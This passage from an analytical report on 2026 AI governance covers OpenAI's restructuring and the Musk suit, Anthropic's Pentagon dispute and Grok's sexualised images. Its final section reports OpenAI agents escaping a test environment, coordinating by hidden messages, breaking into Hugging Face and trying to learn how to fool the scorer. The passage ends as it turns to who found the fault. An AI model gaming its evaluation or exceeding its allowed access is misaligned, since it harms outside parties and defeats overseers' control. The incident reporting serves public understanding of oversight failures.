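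Some of these ties are more worrying than others. A bank that buys OpenAI's software has little reason to want an unsafe release, while an investor in OpenAI's suppliers may profit from faster growth. The California agreement requires most of OpenAI's directors to be independent, but the board decides who qualifies.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs its competitor xAI, sued OpenAI in 2024, arguing that it had broken a charitable trust and enriched itself unjustly. The suit sought $150 billion, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026).

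On 18 May 2026 nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had brought these claims too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding two days later. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal analysis, points out that neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Because OpenAI won on the deadline, other nonprofits can learn very little from the verdict about how far they can commercialise.

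The case continued after the verdict, although Tabios described it as the end of the legal battle. Musk and xAI also claim that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition, for example by discouraging OpenAI's investors from backing its competitors. The judge doubted these claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI, but did not dismiss them. In July, she appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute. OpenAI has countersued for unfair competition, and Musk and xAI denied its accusations on 10 August. As of that date, the judge had not granted Musk's request to appeal the May decision before the rest of the case ended.

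### What investors wanted, and the delayed listing

Investors wanted shares with no cap on profits that they could eventually sell on a stock market. In return, they accepted that they could not elect the directors and that the directors would have to ignore investors' interests on safety questions.

Investors put in $122 billion of new money despite these terms. Excluding that money, OpenAI's valuation in March 2026 was $730 billion, 46% more than the $500 billion of October 2025. The rise suggests that investors did not consider the safety conditions very costly. Most of it may reflect the growth of the business and enthusiasm for AI, so it does not show that investors valued the conditions.

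OpenAI filed paperwork for a stock market listing in June 2026 but now plans to list in 2027, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. Greg Brockman, its president, said the company would go public "when it's the right time for us". It has struggled to raise money privately, first seeking $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then lowering its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Mint attributes the weaker demand to market nervousness about AI. Slow growth may have contributed. Gupta reports in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* that revenue hardly grew in the two months to the end of November and fell short of the company's projections.

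Neither article blames the foundation's control for these difficulties. Governance has still become an issue for the listing because, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, ten state attorneys general asked the federal securities regulator to examine Altman's business dealings. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the committee's contract will survive a listing. Selling shares to the public need not end the foundation's control, since many listed technology companies have special shares that give founders control.

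### Have the conditions made a difference?

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers comes from the Musk trial, where Kolter testified in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". The committee had caused other delays by asking for more information, and he said that nobody had resisted when it used its authority.

Kolter gave no details of the models or the risks in the testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes. The delays may have happened before the restructuring, because the committee has had its oversight powers since September 2024. The attorneys general mostly preserved an existing check that OpenAI might otherwise have weakened. Kolter's testimony shows that this check works at least sometimes, but not that the attorneys general's conditions caused either delay.

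The clearest result of the conditions is the appointment of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026 as the second director to serve only on the foundation's board. *OpenAI Report Card* dismisses this as the bare minimum and suggests it may have been a public relations move after the attack on Hugging Face. The attack may well explain the timing and the choice of a safety researcher, but the conditions required OpenAI to appoint someone by late October anyway.

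Most of the other conditions are hard to check from outside. Shortly before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain went through 20 commitments in the agreements:

| Not For Private Gain's verdict | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Uncertain, or not yet due | 3 |

Even these critics found no definite breach, but they could confirm only a quarter of the commitments. The three commitments in doubt are among the most important: the duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions, the resources for the foundation, and the directors' independence.

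The lack of resources is the easiest of these problems to fix. The coalition found no public sign that the foundation had any staff to oversee the company, which leaves the work to part-time directors. Taylor testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization", which suggests that he does not see oversight as the nonprofit's main job.

The foundation can afford to hire specialists. It is now the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which reposts a New York Times report. In March it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. A hundred specialists at $500,000 each would cost $50 million, or 5% of that $1 billion, and the company must provide free of charge the staff the foundation reasonably needs.

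The attack on Hugging Face is the hardest case for defenders of the structure. OpenAI's framework for releases still dated from before the restructuring and did not mention the committee's power to halt a model. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the earlier escapes by OpenAI's agents, though OpenAI has said the committee would oversee the investigation.

OpenAI later put safety before revenue in some decisions. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which the company said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Both decisions fit the duty to consider only the mission, but fear of lawsuits or of another attack could explain them equally well, and OpenAI has not publicly attributed either to the committee.

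Bonta's November 2026 lawsuit names the foundation as a defendant alongside the company. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all its known incidents and answered Bonta's subpoenas mostly with information already public. If this is true, the regular meetings he negotiated in 2025 did not get him the information he needed. OpenAI told CBS News that it had engaged constructively with his office and that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major developer has.

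Bonta sued under unfair competition and public nuisance laws instead of seeking to enforce the 2025 agreement. These laws may be easier to use. He would need evidence of directors' reasons to prove that they had considered shareholders' profits in a safety decision, but in a nuisance case he can focus on what OpenAI's agents did and the danger they created for others.

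## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

California and Delaware used their authority over OpenAI to obtain safety conditions, but in early 2026 the federal government pressed Anthropic to remove two restrictions on the use of its model, Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. The government responded by declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it normally keeps for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

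### From contract to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Much of the public record of what followed is in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued in August. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It had already given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The terms of use for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but they had always excluded the two disputed uses.

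That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and kept two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated politely for three months, exchanging draft contract language. But both sides were also arguing in public, and an incident in January had made defence officials suspicious. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic raised concerns about Claude's use in an overseas operation, which press reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.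 In Lin's account, an unnamed Anthropic executive made a comment to a software vendor, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Claude as too dangerous to rely on and the second as essential.

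Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March, he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

### The Pentagon's argument

Commanders need to know what their equipment will do. If a model refuses a task during an operation, soldiers may die, and the company that trained it to refuse will not be there to fix the problem. Someone also has to decide whether a use falls within the company's limits, which is hard to do during a battle. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception.

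Another argument for the Pentagon's position is democratic. Voters elect the president and Congress, who decide what the military may do, and can vote them out, but nobody elected Amodei. If he may forbid one lawful use because he thinks the law inadequate, another chief executive may forbid a different one, and the military's options would depend on its suppliers' opinions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a careful version of this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backs the Pentagon. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

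None of this requires Anthropic to intend harm. A model is also harder to inspect than a truck. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

These are good reasons to buy from another company, but weaker reasons to stop a defence contractor from using Claude in its payroll department, as Hegseth's announcement would have done. The black-box problem also applies to other companies' models, and the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other model of its kind.

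It is also unclear how much the Pentagon needed the two uses. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that work without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). If that was true, Anthropic's limits would have barely restricted the military in practice, and the dispute was mainly about who gets to set them.

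### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic defended each limit on different grounds. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could cause. Anthropic tests Claude and knows its failures best, so its warning deserves some weight even from people who think generals should make the final decision.

Anthropic argued that "lawful" is too weak a standard for surveillance because legislators wrote the existing rules before AI made it practical to analyse information about everyone. If an agency can lawfully obtain people's location records, purchases and social media posts, an AI system could use them to profile millions of people, whereas a few analysts could study only a few hundred. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

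Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier, and Anthropic did not claim a right to the Pentagon's business. The Pentagon had also worked under both limits for two years without calling them a security risk.

Anthropic had much less control over the military's use of Claude than the talk of a "veto" suggests. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude, and it could not change or switch off a model once the military had installed it. Its limits on Pentagon use were contract terms that it had no technical means to enforce. This weakens the fear that Anthropic might interfere in a battle. But it also makes the limits less effective as protection against surveillance, because Anthropic would probably not have known if the Pentagon had broken them.

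The two sides still describe the limits differently. According to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said on CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms prohibited weapons development and battlefield management. RedState's account of the appeals court's ruling lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic permits. Michael may have had the stricter commercial terms in mind, but Anthropic had offered the Pentagon more freedom than his description implies.

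### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Hegseth's January order required an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so OpenAI presumably accepted the wording Anthropic had rejected. Hegseth had told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

OpenAI's agreement reportedly included a "safety layer". In a memo to his staff, which the press later published, Amodei called it "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about it. He had just lost a customer to OpenAI, so his word alone is not good evidence.

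If the safety layer consists of technical controls, it could in principle protect people better than Anthropic's terms, which nobody could enforce technically, but that depends on who decides what it blocks. If OpenAI must permit everything lawful, it cannot use the layer to stop lawful surveillance, which was what Anthropic worried about most.

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in California over one designation and in Washington, D.C., over the other. The California case also covered Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on doing business with the company. The two courts reached opposite results.

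| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
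| Why the government acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| No chance to respond beforehand | Violated Anthropic's rights | Harmless error |
| Result | Struck down, 27 August | Upheld, 25 September |

The wording of the laws explains much of the difference. In the appeals court's decision, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse something. He did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought the law concerned "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*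 (2026) reports that she thought FASCSA also required malicious intent.

On Katsas's broad reading, every frontier developer manipulates its product, because each trains its models to refuse some requests. Whether the government treats that as a security risk would then depend largely on whether officials object to the particular refusals. Anthropic makes a similar point in its request for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)).

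The wording does not explain why the courts disagreed about the government's motive. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that both rulings rest on the same basic facts and record. Lin relied on Hegseth's complaints about Anthropic's "arrogance" and on a Pentagon memo that listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. She also cited an email in which Michael told Amodei "I think we are very close here" the day after the designation, which he would be unlikely to write if he believed Anthropic might sabotage the Pentagon's weapons.

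The appeals court gave more weight to two incidents that Lin had discounted. In one, Anthropic had reportedly objected to a military operation. In the other, Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

Both rulings could be partly right. Anthropic's refusal of a contract term could explain why the Pentagon stopped using Claude for its own work, but it cannot easily explain why Trump banned Claude from every federal agency or why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from all military contractors. Those measures look much more like punishment. Even so, Hegseth made both formal designations on the same day, which makes it harder to believe that only one was retaliation.

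Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the broader measures. The FASCSA designation remains in force, so the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work. According to Mondaq, contractors must remove Claude only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

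### Support from outside the company

Fifteen outside groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, and one person, Thayer, filed a brief supporting the government. Anthropic's supporters included retired military officers, Catholic theologians, civil liberties groups, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google. People rarely file briefs for their employer's competitor, particularly one that has just lost business to their employer.

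The 15 to 1 count does not measure public opinion, since people choose to file briefs and often have support from lawyers or an organisation. Many filers also cared more about the government's methods than about Anthropic's limits. The technology trade associations feared that their own members could face similar penalties without warning. One of them, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, also campaigns against state AI laws, and it can oppose both kinds of government intervention without having any view on autonomous weapons. In the California case, 38 people who work in AI warned that the sanctions would discourage experts from discussing the technology's dangers openly.

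### Customers and investors

Business customers reacted more to the sanctions than to the principle behind them. More than a hundred contacted Anthropic with what the company described as "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its Food and Drug Administration work. Military contractors began looking for ways to stop relying on Claude. These accounts come from Anthropic's managers, who were trying to prove harm, but the government did not dispute the accounts.

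The Pentagon contract was a small part of Anthropic's business. Spread evenly over two years, the full $200 million would have been $100 million a year, about 2% of the company's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion. The sanctions put much more revenue from other customers at risk. Anthropic estimated that the full set would cost it 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

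The courts disagreed about how seriously to take the harm to Anthropic. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's description of a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". In the California case, the government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen since the sanctions. Lin answered that her preliminary injunction had blocked the sanctions since March, so the rise did not show that they were harmless.

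Anthropic told the California court that investors had also raised concerns with the company. The Omidyar Network, the Nathan Cummings Foundation and several other investors joined a brief supporting Anthropic, but most of them invest partly for social reasons and are not typical of the market. Analysts at PitchBook, a financial data company, treated the dispute as a political risk. This classification makes sense because the possible losses depended on what officials and judges would do next and hardly at all on the quality of Claude.

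Investors' purchases of Anthropic shares provide better evidence. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, eight weeks after losing in the appeals court. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, reports that the company raised $81.3 billion. Buyers knew about the designation, but the sale doesn't show whether they admired the company's stand or simply noticed that the sanctions still in force affected little of its revenue.

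The next day Michael repeated on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk. Before the market opened, the shares were trading at about $87.63, roughly 10% below their previous close of $97.17. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, complained about the timing of the interview. But the price had already fallen from a high of $115.10 on the first day, so no one can tell how much of the drop Michael caused, if any.

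### Military work and the Minab strike

Some critics think Anthropic gave the military too much latitude. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index faulted it for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

The American military has confirmed that it used advanced AI tools in the Iran conflict and says that humans make the final decisions. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations there even after the contract talks collapsed. Neither statement shows that Claude had a role in the Minab strike. Claude could have helped to choose the target, summarised unrelated intelligence, or played no part.

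Anthropic can't easily settle the question because it can't see the military's prompts, and the Pentagon has the records. In his statement of 26 February, which was not about Minab, Amodei wrote that the military, not private companies, "makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. This helped answer the charge that the company wanted a veto, but it is much less reassuring to anyone who wants to know whether Anthropic would object if its model contributed to the deaths of children.

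Anthropic's limits would probably not have prevented such a use. If Claude suggested a target and an officer approved the strike, that would involve neither an autonomous weapon nor surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's terms could therefore satisfy someone who judges developers by whether they keep humans in charge of weapons. They could not satisfy someone who judges developers by whether their models help to kill people, and who would also want to know how carefully the officer checked Claude's output.

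Despite their criticism, the index's reviewers gave Anthropic the highest grade of any company for Current Harms, the domain that includes military use.

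## xAI: the Grok image scandal and the SpaceX share sale

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, got an F for Current Harms, mainly because people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of women and children. Many of those images appeared on X, the social network that xAI owned. Regulators in several countries opened investigations in January 2026. In June, investors paid $75 billion for new shares in SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which had bought xAI in February.

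### How many images?

On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature that altered real photos on request, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Some users asked Grok to undress people or put them in sexual poses. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports that the flood of such requests began on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini.

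Grok posted its images publicly, so outsiders could count them. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. By its conservative estimate, at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 9 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that an AI-assisted analysis classified 12,995 of the sample as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the CCDH estimated 23,000 sexualised images of children.

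The newspaper counted only women and covered fewer days than the CCDH. The CCDH's figure for women alone was almost 2 million, which is closer to the newspaper's total.

The estimate for children is much less precise than the overall total because it rests on about 100 images in the sample. Chance alone could put the true number between about 18,500 and 27,500, and the software may also have misjudged some ages. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the CCDH's figure is an estimate, not a minimum or a legal finding.

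Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that the CCDH also did not check whether people had consented to the edits. Some users, like Musk, edited pictures of themselves, so the 3 million estimate is not a count of victims.

### xAI's response

The company first blamed users, warning on 4 January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to the Future of Life Institute. On 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), it limited the feature to paying users, which reduced the number of people who could make the images without restricting what they could make. On 14 January, 16 days after the launch, it added technical limits on editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

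At the CCDH's average rate of about 270,000 a day, Grok would have made roughly 1.4 million more sexualised images in the five days after the first statement.

Users chose what to ask for, and many behaved terribly, but Grok made the images and published them from its own account, on a network with the same owner. The limits of 14 January also show that the company could block many of these requests within about two weeks once it decided to.

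Those limits applied to Grok's account on X. The Future of Life Institute cites a Guardian investigation that found people could still make such images in the separate Grok app and share them on X. Reuters also found that Grok would sexualise pictures of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026).

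xAI had put little into preventing this kind of misuse. Vergnolle cites internal documents, reported by the Washington Post, which suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. X had published three annual reports on the risks of its service, and none of them mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

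### What regulators did

Ofcom, the British regulator of online services, contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the worst cases can ask a court to block its site in the UK (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*).

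The European Commission opened its own case later that month. The table gives the legal ground of each and its outcome so far.

| | Ofcom | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Online Safety Act | Digital Services Act, Articles 34, 35 and 42 |
| What X may have failed to do | Assess the risks before changing its service, keep illegal images away from users and remove them quickly, protect children from pornography | Assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok to X, and send the Commission a report on them before the launch |
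| Outcome | Undecided in October 2026, with no provisional findings | Undecided in early December 2026 |

Ofcom obtained some changes without a ruling. In its October update, Ofcom said it had found during the investigation that some users could see pornography on X without proving their age, and that X had since fixed this. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, also stopped people in the UK from making or viewing pornographic images in the separate Grok app.

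Ofcom had less authority over the Grok app. Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026) explains that British law treats an AI-made image that a user shares on a social network like any other post. But the law does not cover every chatbot that people use alone, and Ofcom said this gap prevented it from investigating illegal images made within the app. Changes to the app depended on xAI's cooperation.

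The EU has also penalised X for failings that did not involve Grok's images. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over misleading verification badges, poor advertising transparency and restricted access for researchers, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's proposals for fixing those problems in July 2026.

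A key issue in the Grok case is whether X could leave Grok out of its risk reports. Vergnolle argues that it could not, because Grok is either part of X's service or a closely related system. If the Commission disagreed, any platform could avoid scrutiny of a risky feature by treating it as a separate product.

An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in early December. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs more rules when it has not yet enforced the ones it has. She is right that an unenforced ban does not help, but this one applies to the tool itself, so it should also cover apps outside social networks.

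California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, relying on state laws against sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. Nairametrics lists Malaysia and Indonesia among the other countries that acted. In March, three teenagers filed a class action in the United States, alleging that Grok had used photos of them to produce child sexual abuse material.

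None of these cases depends on the new rules for frontier developers. Neither SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident nor the EU code's list of four main dangers mentions sexual images.

The Pentagon, meanwhile, was becoming a customer. It had chosen Grok for its GenAI.mil platform a week before the feature launched. In January, with the scandal under way, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would go live on the Pentagon's network. Senator Elizabeth Warren later demanded details of xAI's access to classified systems, citing the images of children among other failures. The Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on use at the same time, so a strict usage policy hurt a supplier's standing there more than a major safety failure did.

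### From fourth place to seventh

Between the December and July editions of the AI Safety Index, Meta overtook xAI by improving, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud overtook it because their scores fell less. The reviewers criticised xAI in every domain:

- **Current Harms (F):** the mass generation of sexualised images, including of minors.
- **Risk Assessment (D-):** "gaping holes" in its testing, with no results on whether its models could automate AI research.
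- **Safety Frameworks (D):** some useful thresholds, but nobody with clear authority to act when a model crosses one, which made them "effectively non-binding".
- **Existential Safety (F):** no evidence of a meaningful safety team or of any continuing work on the subject.
- **Governance (F):** no published whistleblowing policy.
- **Information Sharing (D):** some of Grok's standing instructions published, but no account of how the model should behave, and no reply to the institute's survey.

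The scandal alone may have cost xAI two places. If the reviewers had given it a C- for Current Harms, the grade that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got, its overall score would have risen by up to:

1.7 ÷ 6 = 0.28

Adding that to xAI's actual score of 0.65 would have put it fifth, with 0.93. The drop in its Information Sharing grade from a C to a D accounts for roughly a third of the 0.52 points it lost. Its score would therefore probably have fallen even without the images, though not as much.

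### What the prospectus told investors

SpaceX had to describe these problems to potential shareholders. Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reports that SpaceX warned in a draft prospectus that it could lose access to some markets because of the investigations. In the filing, SpaceX also disclosed several lawsuits over Grok's image features and said it intended to "defend itself vigorously", according to *SpaceX Warns That Grok’s NSFW AI Is Risky Business* (2026).

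The warning in the prospectus gave buyers the chance to consider a possible ban. It does not show that SpaceX thought a ban was likely, because companies list many risks, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

The prospectus also warned about Musk himself. 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Just Told the SEC What Could Crash Its Stock Overnight* (2026) quotes a passage saying that his actions and statements could help or harm the share price and the company's relations with customers and regulators. The bikini picture of 31 December is a good example of how this could happen.

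Shareholders can do very little about that risk. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two classes of shares. The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board. Musk held 85.1% of the votes before the sale, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*, and he kept control afterwards. He is also chief executive and chairs the board. Stock exchange rules exempt companies with a controlling shareholder from some requirements, such as having a majority of independent directors, and SpaceX planned to use such exemptions.

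Musk has no charitable mission to serve, unlike OpenAI's foundation, which also controls its company through special shares. If he decided that Grok should have fewer restrictions, no other shareholder could outvote him.

SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, publicly objected to omissions about xAI in SpaceX's IPO filing, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. Its letter raised the question of testing xAI's assets for impairment, an unexpected fall in value that a company must record in its accounts. The objection was about accounting, but a safety failure could also lead to an impairment if regulators shut Grok out of a large market.

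### What the price can show

SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) describes the 11 June sale as 555,555,555 shares at $135 each, for a total of $75 billion. The price valued the company at about $1.77 trillion, so the buyers got roughly 4% of it and a smaller share of the votes.

Investors provided $75 billion in the share sale despite the scandal, the open investigations and Musk's control. The money also made xAI's work easier to fund. SpaceX's AI business lost $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and at that rate $75 billion would cover seven and a half years of losses if SpaceX spent it on nothing else.

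The price does not show what buyers thought of xAI's safety record, because they were also buying into a rocket and satellite business. Starlink, the satellite internet service, brought in nearly 70% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025. If xAI made up a fifth of the company's value and the scandal led buyers to value xAI 10% lower, SpaceX as a whole would be worth 2% less, or about $35 billion. Nobody could detect a 2% discount in the price of a company whose shares had never traded publicly before.

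Some investors may have stayed away because of Grok, but the sale's success doesn't show how many. Others may have disliked Musk's control but bought anyway because they wanted a share of Starlink. Buyers could not have known about the F that the Future of Life Institute gave xAI a month later, though the December edition had already given the company a D.

Some investors may even have welcomed the attention. Vergnolle links to a March 2026 Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. This is only a suspicion, and the SpaceX sale is not evidence for it.

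How SpaceX's shares react to a ruling by Ofcom or the Commission would be more informative. If they fell sharply within minutes of a large fine or an order to restrict Grok, while the rest of the market was steady, it is very unlikely that the value of the rockets and satellites would explain the fall.

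## OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

An agent is a model that carries out long tasks on its own, using software tools. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents left an isolated test environment at the company and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. Nobody had asked them to attack it, whereas Grok made its worst images at users' request.

Outsiders have since judged OpenAI on whether it noticed the fault on its own, how quickly it told those affected, whether it let others investigate, and what it gave up to prevent a repeat.

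### What the agents did

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can break into software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the test would measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They worked out how to leave each other messages, reached the internet and guessed that Hugging Face might hold useful material.

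Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The scorer did not run the check they were trying to evade, so the attack did not raise their scores.

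The main dates are these:

- **27 June:** A security alert leads OpenAI's staff to agents misusing an internal service during the test. They decide not to stop it.
- **5 July:** After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the service. It makes repairs and resumes testing on 7 July.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents break into Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it.
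- **17 July:** OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July:** OpenAI's monitoring flags unusual activity in its own systems.
- **20 July:** OpenAI finds that its agents were the likely cause, tells Hugging Face and begins to contain them.
- **21 July:** OpenAI makes its role public.
- **26 August:** OpenAI publishes its technical report. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, publish a joint one.

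Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

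### Who found the fault

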